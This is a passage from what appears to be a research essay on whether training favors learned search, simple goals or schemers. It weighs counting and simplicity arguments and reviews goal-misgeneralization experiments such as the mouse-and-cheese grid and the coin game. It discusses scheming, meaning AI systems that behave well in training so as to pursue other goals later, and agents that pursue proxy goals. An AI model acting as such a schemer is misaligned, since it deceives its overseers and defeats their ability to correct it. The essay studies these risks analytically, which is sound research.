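Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect search, the first of which is that it pays off when tasks vary. Training can put its effort into tuning habits, or into building a network that works out what to do for itself. They measure this effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training has $P$ bits to spend, there are $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. A network that can do $x$ bits of search per situation costs $f(x)$ bits to build, and the rest goes into tuning, split among the situations. Each situation then gets a total of

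$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Let $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. The best value of $x$ is then $N/2$, if the budget allows it. With two situations, the best network does one bit of search, which raises the total from 5,000 bits to 5,000.5. With 100 situations, it does 50 bits of search, which raises the total from 100 bits to 125.

This argument's weakness is its assumption that situations have nothing in common. "Don't push a box into a corner" is good advice in nearly every Sokoban level, so a network only has to learn it once. If 100 situations fall into two groups, and the situations within each group share the same heuristics, $N$ is effectively two and search has little advantage. Variety favors search only to the extent that different situations need different heuristics.

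To test this premise, we could train many networks on more and less varied tasks and count how many learn to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning mechanism in all five networks they examined. That result is compatible with a true share as low as 55% of networks, and all five had learned the same game, so it doesn't show that variety was the cause. Nobody appears to have made the full comparison outside small environments that researchers build around known rival strategies.

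### How much search compresses

The second premise is that search compresses a complicated policy, because the network stores a method for working out what to do instead of storing what to do in every case. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single long maze, where listing every turn takes many bits but a general maze-solving algorithm is fairly short. If the algorithm takes 5,000 bits and listing the turns takes one bit per junction, the algorithm is shorter once the maze has more than 5,000 junctions, even though training contains only that maze.

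A smaller example shows how much this depends on the variety of goals. Suppose the goal can be in any cell of an open 11 by 11 grid and the agent in any other, which gives $121 \times 120 = 14{,}520$ pairs. A table with one of four moves for each pair takes 2 bits per entry, or 29,040 bits. The rule "reduce the distance to the goal" covers every pair, and if we assume that it takes 200 bits as a program, it is 28,840 bits shorter than the table.

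If the goal is always in the same cell, the table shrinks to 120 entries, or 240 bits. The rule still takes 200 bits, plus about 7 to specify which cell is the goal, so it is only 33 bits shorter than the table. A slightly longer program for the rule would remove that advantage.

A more basic problem with this comparison is that a heuristic solution doesn't have to be a table. Four rules, one for each direction, such as "if the goal is further right, move right", also cover all 14,520 pairs. They take about as few bits as "reduce the distance" and involve no search or prediction. So the example shows that compression favors general rules over memorized answers, but not that it favors search over general heuristics.

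Separating those requires a task in which the obvious step can lead to a dead end. Sokoban is such a task. It is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in that class, so there is probably no short list of heuristics that solves every level. But training doesn't require a perfect score, and a long list of heuristics may solve most levels.

The direct test would compress a network that plans and one that uses heuristics, both with the same architecture and loss, and compare their compressed sizes. Comparing their local learning coefficients could serve the same purpose. The Sokoban and chess studies show where plans are, but they don't measure how many bits the planning takes. A comparison of the two kinds of network also seems to be missing for anything larger than small test environments.

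### A short program and a solution that is cheap in weights

Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), points out that people use "simple" in two senses here. One is the length of the network's algorithm if rewritten as a program in a language like Python, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity. The other is the number of weights the network needs for the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers the second because it doesn't require choosing a programming language, and because weights are a resource that training has to allocate.

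The two can differ a lot in the grid. Suppose the network receives the coordinates of the agent and the goal as four numbers. It can then compute a score for each move by subtracting one coordinate from another, which takes at most $4 \times 4 = 16$ weights. Now suppose instead that each cell has its own input, which is 1 if the agent is there and 0 otherwise, with another 121 inputs for the goal. The same subtraction takes $4 \times 242 = 968$ weights, because the network has to store where every cell is. The program is equally short in both cases. (A table with a hidden neuron for every pair would need 14,520 neurons.)

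If the goal is fixed and each cell has its own input, the network needs four weights for each of the 120 starting cells, or 480 in all. It needs the same number whether we think of it as following the rule or as storing a table, because the rule is just one way of filling in the table.

Carlsmith applies the distinction to an argument that training favors *schemers*, meaning AI systems that behave well in training because this helps them pursue some other goal later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training can select a very simple one. Carlsmith estimates how many fewer weights a simpler goal might need. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model.

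Even this estimate is too high, because a capable model has to represent honesty anyway to understand what people want from it. Only the extra weights needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal should count. Pointing to one of $2^{50}$ concepts takes at most 50 bits on average in an efficient code. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith adds that a schemer may require weights for reasoning that other models don't need, such as working out when to stop cooperating.

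Whether 50 bits is negligible depends on why training favors simplicity. Carlsmith's preferred reason is that a simpler algorithm frees weights for other uses, and freeing 50 weights out of a trillion would hardly help. But if training found solutions with probability proportional to their volume, every extra bit would halve the chance of finding a solution, so 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about $10^{15}$. To choose between these accounts, we would need to know how the volume of a network's low-loss region changes with its goal, which nobody has measured for a model of that kind.

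### Whether training favors compressed policies

The third premise is that training favors policies with short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues mention explicit causes, such as penalties on the weights, and an implicit bias in the architecture towards simple functions. There is real evidence for such a bias, but the argument works only if "simple" means the same here as in the second premise. Search is simple as a program, whereas experiments have mostly shown that networks favor functions that are simple for that particular network.

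In a review of research on the inductive biases of SGD, Quintin Pope discusses an experiment in which the simpler solution differs between these two senses. The networks learned a simple linear feature that classified most of the data and then memorized the exceptions, although a slightly more complex feature would have classified everything correctly. Pope reports that this persisted through 2.5 million training steps with weight decay. A learner that minimized program length would presumably have switched to the better feature. The choice of optimizer also matters. Dragutinović and colleagues found that spectral gradient descent memorized pairings for which SGD learned a shared rule.

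Search is also at a disadvantage because gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and can find an algorithm only by a path along which performance mostly improves. Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. They also contrast training with evolution, which has to describe a brain indirectly through a much shorter string of DNA. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it lacks that particular pressure to compress.

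Researchers could test this premise by ranking policies by compressed size and checking whether the smaller ones turn up in more training runs. Two studies have done similar work on other kinds of solution, but neither compared search with heuristics. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* predicted the order in which image classifiers adopt different features, and Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient to shift how often networks learned each of two bracket rules.

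### The cost of computation time

Search can be described more briefly than heuristics but takes more computation, so a preference for fast algorithms works against it. Hubinger and colleagues expect such a preference to push training towards computing heuristics in advance. They conjecture that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

Suppose a search algorithm takes 5,000 bits to describe and a million operations per decision, while a set of heuristics takes 500,000 bits and 1,000 operations. If training treats each operation as equivalent to $c$ extra bits, it prefers search when $c$ is below about 0.5 and heuristics when $c$ is higher. Arguing from compression alone means assuming that $c$ is zero.

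In an ordinary network, $c$ is hard to interpret because every pass performs the same number of operations, whichever mechanism the network uses. A slower algorithm therefore takes no extra computation as long as it fits in the network. The number of layers limits how many consecutive steps the network can perform, and Leela has 15. In a position with 30 legal moves per turn, there are 27,000 sequences of three moves, far too many to examine one after another, so Leela's look-ahead has to be selective or work on many moves in parallel.

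A network with memory can search for longer, because it can store intermediate results and continue the same search at the next step. The Sokoban network runs its three layers three times before every move and keeps its plan from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues cite an earlier result that such a network solved 4.7% more levels when given extra computing time at the start. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering also get many more consecutive steps, which should make search easier for them to learn.

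In the Sokoban result, the network got extra computation time after it had already learned the game, so the result shows that the network can use the time, but not whether training produces planners less often when time is limited. To test this, we could vary the network's depth or penalize computation during training, and count how many runs learn to plan.

### Counting the goals that fit

The counting argument assumes that a network has a goal. Many goals would lead a capable network to behave well in training, but few of them are what was intended. In Carlsmith's version, a schemer can get a high reward with any of a very wide range of goals, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

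Belrose and Pope object that the counting argument gives an absurd result in other cases. They consider a network trained on 992 additions of four-digit numbers. The network could answer the nearly 100 million other additions in any way without affecting its training loss, so almost all the functions that fit the training data are wrong nearly everywhere else. By the same reasoning, the network should fail on new additions, but in practice such networks generalize. Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to favor one. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

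The main reply, which several readers made in the discussion under the essay, is that we should count programs, or settings of the weights, rather than functions. Simple functions have far more programs. Suppose programs are strings of 100 bits. A function that needs only 20 of them leaves 80 bits free, so it has $2^{80}$ programs. A function that needs 60 has $2^{40}$. If $2^{30}$ of these more complicated functions fit the training data, they have $2^{70}$ programs between them, and the simple function is still about 1,000 times as likely as all of them together. This correctly predicts generalization. But if $2^{50}$ of them fit, they have $2^{90}$ programs, and together they are about 1,000 times as likely as the simple function.

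So a counting argument can avoid the objection if it weights each goal by the number of parameter settings that produce it. It then requires an estimate of those numbers, and it holds only if training produces goals roughly in proportion to them. This is the volume hypothesis applied to goals, so the evidence for and against that hypothesis applies here too.

Another reply is that overfitting and scheming aren't analogous. A function that overfits has to specify its wrong answers one by one, but a schemer can work out the right answers from its understanding of the training process, so nearly any goal, including a very simple one, can produce them. This reply assumes a model that can reason this way and has long-term goals. It also doesn't apply to agents in simple games. A commenter on the essay points out that in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moving the coin in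 a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make agents go for the coin, though many odder rules would also have fit those episodes.

Belrose and Pope also deny that goals are the right things to count. In their view, a network learns many context-dependent habits, and a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behavior, not a separate part that training fills in. The Sokoban network is some evidence against this view, since it has identifiable representations of targets and of the plan for reaching them. But the moves the chess network plans can differ from the moves it makes, which is some evidence for the view.

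*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) traces the difficulty to Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. The word "random" therefore has no definite meaning here until we specify the process that generates the chord.

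Critics of the post reply that under almost any reasonable way of generating minds, only a tiny fraction of possible goals would be compatible with human survival. The author answers that this is another counting argument, this time about ways of generating minds, and draws a comparison with biology. Most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, yet it isn't hard for selection to produce legs.

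Unlike with random chords, we know the process that produces a trained neural network. An optimizer trains it on a dataset, from starting weights drawn from a known distribution. To settle the counting argument, we would therefore measure the share of starting points from which training leads to each goal, which is close to what Scherlis and Belrose propose to estimate. Nobody has done this for the goals of a large model. In the one-layer corridor network, every run with $k = 2$ ends at the same goal, so simply counting the two possible goals would wrongly give even odds.

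## Experiments in which the rival strategies are known in advance

Nobody can list every goal a large model might learn, but in a small enough environment researchers can write down the rival strategies before training and then check which one each network follows. They can also estimate how complex each strategy is and see whether the networks learn the simpler one.

### Heading for the corner or for the cheese

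Elliott and colleagues did this in an open 11 by 11 grid with walls around the edge. A mouse (the agent) and a piece of cheese start in different cells, and at each step the network picks one of four moves. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, which shrinks by 2% for every step after the first, so shorter routes earn a larger reward.

The network sees the grid as a small image. It has 15 convolutional layers, which look for the same patterns at every position, and a few ordinary layers after them. By the paper's description that comes to about 197,000 weights. It learned by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes moves more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. In 40% of the training episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the other 60% it was equally likely to be in any cell. (A figure caption in the paper puts the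 first share at about a third, but the reported setting works out at 40%.)

Performance stayed level for long stretches and then improved quickly. Out of 25 runs with different random seeds, 23 passed through all three of these strategies, in this order:

| Strategy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
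| Take a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

By this measure, the strategy that always seeks the cheese is the most complex of the three, even though "pursue the goal" may sound simpler than "go to the usual place".

However, the study does not show a choice between equally good strategies. An agent that only moves up and left can reach a randomly placed cheese from 29% of starting arrangements, so the second strategy succeeds in about 57% of training episodes and the third in all of them.

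Elliott and colleagues explain the delay with the free-energy formula, under which a simpler strategy can beat a better one until there is enough data. They suggest this could be a cause of goal misgeneralization. The formula correctly predicts the order of the strategies but, taken literally, not the timing. The corner strategy gives up about 0.37 of the average reward, and its LLC is lower by 203. Ignoring the smaller terms, a Bayesian learner should switch to the cheese after about 4,600 episodes. Each gradient step used 9,600 parallel environments, so the switch should come within the first step. In the paper's example run, the agent was still heading for the corner after 2,000 steps, or more than 19 million episodes. Elliott and colleagues don't claim a literal match, but the gap is large enough that the delay may have little to do with a preference for simplicity, and gradient descent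 may just be slow to find the better strategy.

The middle strategy isn't a necessary stage either. When later rewards shrank by only 1% per step and at least 60% of episodes had a randomly placed cheese, agents went straight from drifting to seeking the cheese. The corner strategy has less advantage over drifting in that case. From the opposite corner, random moves up and left take 23.5 steps on average to reach the top left, compared with 20 by a shortest path, and the extra steps reduce the reward only slightly when the discount is mild.

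There are other reasons to be careful with the three averages:

- The LLC rises as the agent's performance improves, so it might just be tracking performance. Elliott and colleagues rejected a straight-line relation between the two (p = 0.0001), but a curved one would pass the same test.
- In the second half of the last phase, the estimates fell although the policy hardly changed. Two networks with the same strategy can therefore have quite different LLCs.
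- The sampler pulled the weights back towards their starting point fairly strongly. If the loss were quadratic, a direction with curvature 0.2 would count only half as much as it should.
- The free-energy formula requires a condition that holds automatically for the best policies but needs separate verification for the other two.

The study does not show that the final network searches or predicts the results of its moves. One simple rule for each direction is enough in an open grid, so all three strategies could be heuristics. The LLC here separates a strategy that depends heavily on the cheese's location from two that depend on it little or not at all.

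### When the cheese is always in the corner

Heading for the corner and going to the cheese tie exactly only if the cheese is in the corner every time. Both strategies then earn the full reward.

Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC under this condition, but only for networks trained with a cheese that sometimes moved. The estimate often spiked or suddenly changed slope when a network switched from one strategy to the other. The estimates varied much more than before, both within and between runs, and the paper gives no averages for the two strategies. These measurements cover the tie, but they are too noisy to show which strategy has the lower LLC.

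We might not learn much from a cleaner estimate of the LLC. When the cheese is always in the corner, the loss depends only on the network's moves in 120 arrangements, and both strategies give the same move in each. As in the corridor, any difference in the LLC would have to come from how the networks compute those moves, not directly from what they would do with the cheese elsewhere.

With ordinary training, agents that have only ever seen the cheese in the corner learn to go to the corner, and they keep going there when the cheese is somewhere else.

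### How often the two goals have to come apart

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* contains the first experiments of this kind. In its coin game, agents kept running to the right after the coin was moved, but they missed it slightly less often than if it had been invisible, so the coin had some influence on their behavior. Placing the coin randomly in as few as 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

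The agents' strategy was harder to change in a maze game. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

One network can also learn two proxies at once. These agents have one part that picks moves and another that estimates future reward. In the coin game, the first part learned to move right, while the second learned to associate reward with a particular location. The network as a whole may therefore not have a single goal.

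Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the effect of training variety more finely. They built three maze games, each with an intended goal and a proxy:

- The mouse should go to the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner.
- The mouse should go to the cheese, which is usually on a dish.
- The mouse should open chests, for which it needs keys. Keys are usually scarce, so collecting every key is usually a good idea.

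They varied the share of training levels on which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key games followed the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the dish game, they stopped at about 1%. These thresholds and the 2% from the coin game differ too much to give a general rule for how much variety is sufficient.

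A theorem in the paper shows why training on a few levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal differ may not prevent an agent from learning the proxy. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and the goals differ on 1% of the levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 of the average reward, so a training method that only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average can return that agent. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

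As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose picking training levels by *regret*, the shortfall between the agent's reward on a level and the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method shows it more of those levels. In the corner game, all versions of the method produced the intended behavior at a share of 1%. The strongest version, which also edits levels and is given the best possible reward on each, worked at the lowest positive share tested in all three games. When it had to estimate the best reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game, where high rewards were hard to find by chance.

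This result is useful for a theory of inductive bias because the mix of levels determined which goal the agent learned, while the architecture and the candidate goals stayed the same. Ranking the goals by description length alone would give the same order for every mix, so it can't explain why the learned goal changed. The LLC could in principle explain it, because changing the levels changes the loss surface.

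The paper reports average rewards rather than the share of runs that learned each goal. That share would be hard to define, because individual agents in the corner game reached the cheese in some positions but not in others, and a count with only two categories would miss this partial success. The region where agents succeeded grew with the share of informative levels.

### Predicting preferences from the order of training

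In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goals agents would pursue in new situations. Their agents navigated 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and 96 trained on one goal and then on another. Another 190 agents had a distracting object in the maze during training. Afterwards, each agent faced 276 pairs of objects, including some with new colors and shapes, in 100 mazes per pair.

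Training without distractors gives agents no information about how to choose between two objects, yet their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score to every object for each agent. For 90% of the pairs left out of the fit, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape mattered more than color. In the 2022 maze experiments, by contrast, agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. So neither color nor shape is the simpler feature for networks in general.

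The values the agent learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new one less. Once the network predicts reward from the shared feature, less error remains to drive learning about the new one.

Their model of this process has only ten variables, one for each color or shape. Training on an object raises the value of its features until the agent pursues it reliably, and more salient features rise faster. In the simplest case, values start at zero and features do not interact. If shape has a salience of 2 and color has a salience of 1, training on a red cross gives a cross of another color $2^2/(2^2+1^2) = 4/5$ of the red cross's value, and a red ring 1/5. The same arithmetic applies to the one-layer corridor network. With $k = 2$, the input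 for the coin's side contributes 4/5 of the score and the constant contributes 1/5, so the agent follows the coin when the two disagree.

Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 constants to all 298 agents together. When they fitted the constants only to agents with one stage of training, the model also predicted agents with two stages well. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order explained only a small part of the variation. They ran each training sequence only once, so the results don't show how much the preferences depend on the random seed.

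The model predicts out-of-distribution behavior fairly well without measuring the complexity of any strategy. But its saliences come from observing similar agents out of distribution. A measure of simplicity would be more useful if it could provide the saliences before those observations.

### The coin problem

Levine reduces this to a mathematical problem about the corridor. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent on the logistic loss to imitate the best moves. The coin is at the right end except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, where its position is random. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network follows "move right" rather than "go to the coin" in a test position where the two rules disagree. The answer should be a formula in terms of $\varepsilon$, the number of hidden neurons and the way the network receives its input.

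For linear policies, the encoding determines which strategy gradient descent prefers, as in the two-weight network. The same is true of infinitely wide networks, provided that training converges as the theorems assume. For finite-width networks, the problem is open for every $\varepsilon$, including zero, even with only two hidden neurons.

A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show where the difficulty comes from. Take $k = 2$ and suppose the coin is always on the right in training, so every input is 2. Training updates any neuron that is active on this input, and if it strengthens the neuron, the neuron's weight $w$ approaches twice its offset $b$. When the coin is on the left, that neuron receives $-2w + b$, or about $-3b$, and switches off, so the output depends only on the other neuron. If the other neuron was off throughout training, which cannot happen in a linear network, it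 still has its random starting weights, and the sign of its output weight determines which way the agent goes. If it is also off when the coin is on the left, the score is exactly zero, which favors neither direction.

The share of exceptions that an agent needs in its training data also depends on the encoding and on how long training lasts. In the one-layer network, if the coin is sometimes on the left, only "go to the coin" fits all the data, and gradient descent eventually learns it. But with $k = 1/2$, both weights starting at zero, and the coin on the left in 1% of examples, the network first learns to move right wherever the coin is. It keeps doing so until about $t = 560$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. If the coin is on the left in 0.1% of examples, the switch takes more than ten times as long. With $k = 2$, the network follows the coin from the start. Abdel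 Sadek and colleagues likewise found that much longer training made agents in the dish game slightly more robust.

The calculation can't be replaced by the general principle that Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) propose in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They suggest that experience always comes divided into distinguished features, such as sight and sound, and that Occam's razor favors hypotheses that depend on as few of them as possible. This principle takes account of the encoding, which is an advantage over counting words in English. But "move right" depends on no features and "go to the coin" depends on at least one, so the principle favors "move right" for every $k$. Gradient descent on the one-layer network favors "go to the coin" when $k = 2$. The two differ because scaling up an input changes how fast a network learns from it without changing how many features a rule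 uses.

### Memorizing tasks or learning a rule for all of them

Experiments with transformers involve a different pair of known strategies. The network has to infer the next answer from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. In a typical task, linear regression, the input lists several points $x$ with values $y = \theta \cdot x$ plus noise, and the network predicts $y$ for a new $x$. Every sequence uses one of $M$ vectors $\theta$ that the researchers fixed before training.

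A network can *memorize* by storing all $M$ vectors, finding the one that best fits the examples and using it to answer. It can instead learn a *general rule*, such as ridge regression, which estimates $\theta$ from the examples alone and works for vectors that never occurred in training. Memorizing gives a lower training loss because it uses the fact that only $M$ vectors are possible. As $M$ grows, this advantage shrinks and the network has more to store. Testing the network on new vectors shows which strategy it uses.

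In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behave like ridge regression and later switch to memorizing. They explain the switch by the same tradeoff between loss and complexity that Elliott and colleagues apply to the mouse, and support this with LLC estimates.

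The tradeoff also predicts how the switch depends on $M$. If memorizing 100 tasks raises the LLC by 200 and lowers the loss by 0.1, the switch again comes at about 19,800 examples. If memorizing 200 tasks raises the LLC by 400 and lowers the loss by only 0.05, the switch comes at about 91,000 examples, 4.6 times as many for twice the number of tasks.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that the time before the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. They model a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of the memorizing answer and the general one, with weights that change during training according to how well each strategy explains the data and how complex it is. This model matched the transformers' predictions almost perfectly throughout training, without using any information from inside the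 networks.

That is the best quantitative success for the tradeoff so far, and much better than the literal calculation for the mouse. But the researchers fit constants in the model to the networks' behavior, so part of the agreement in timing comes from the fit. The model also relies on knowing both strategies exactly. And the two strategies have different training losses, so the loss eventually determines which one prevails, as it does for the mouse.

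In the mouse case, the strategy that works everywhere is the complex one and is learned last, whereas in the regression tasks it is the simple one and is later abandoned during training. These experiments therefore give no general support to the claim that simple strategies generalize, or to its opposite.

### A planner and a heuristic network at equal loss

None of these experiments compares a network that plans with one that uses heuristics when both fit the training data equally well, although the components needed for such a comparison exist. As a step towards it, Elliott and colleagues suggest extending their grid to mazes and testing whether LLC estimates can detect changes in behavior on unfamiliar levels.

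A maze version could work as follows:

1. **Choose two programs.** One finds the shortest path to the cheese. The other uses only local rules, such as "reduce the distance to the cheese, and if a wall is in the way, follow it to the right". Keep only mazes in which both programs pick the same move in every position, and train networks to imitate those moves. Either strategy can then bring the training loss close to zero.
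2. **Make reference networks of both kinds.** Train several networks to imitate the path-finder on all mazes and several more, with the same architecture, to imitate the local rules on all mazes. Continue training each on the selected mazes until the losses match.
3. **Verify the mechanisms.** Test the networks on mazes where the programs disagree. Then change how a network represents a distant wall. A planner should change its first move if the wall blocks its route, while a network that follows local rules should not react.
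4. **Compute every measure.** These would include a form of flatness that rescaling leaves alone, total volume, the LLC, compressed size, a PAC-Bayes bound with a prior chosen in advance, and the size of the weights. Write down which strategy each measure favors.
5. **Count.** Train at least 100 new networks on the selected mazes, with fresh starting weights, and classify them with the tests from step 3. Include categories for mixtures and for networks that fit neither description.

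The verification in step 3 has to test whether the network uses distant walls, because only that can show that it plans. Finding the cheese's position in the activations is not enough, since a network that follows local rules needs that position too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* recovered 83% to 99% of goal positions from a language model's activations, depending on the size of the grid, although the probe also marked neighboring cells as the goal. The same probe recovered little detail about the walls.

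The reference networks in step 2 could also give misleading results. The path-finders have learned to solve mazes outside the selected set, and Fan and colleagues found that extra training data reduces a network's volume. A planner that arose from the selected mazes alone might be less constrained. If any planners appear in step 5, researchers should score them and see whether the ranking holds. They should also score several networks of each kind, because LLC estimates for a single strategy varied widely between Elliott's checkpoints.

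One comparison would prove very little. With two strategies, a measure has a 50% chance of identifying the more common one by luck. If six measures are tested and their results are independent coin flips, the chance that at least one is right is over 98%. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment under perhaps ten conditions, varying the input encoding, network depth, optimizer, scale of the starting weights and weight decay. The more common strategy also has to change between conditions, because otherwise a measure that always ranks heuristics first could be right every time without tracking anything about training.

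The experiment would need a modest amount of compute by current standards. Each of Elliott's training runs took about three hours on one graphics card, and each LLC estimate took five. At those rates, ten conditions with 100 runs each would take 3,000 hours, and LLC estimates for 20 networks per condition would take another 1,000. The other measures would add to this, and total volume may be infeasible to measure for a network of this size. Step 1 is probably the harder part, because the local rules must solve a varied set of mazes but fail clearly on others.
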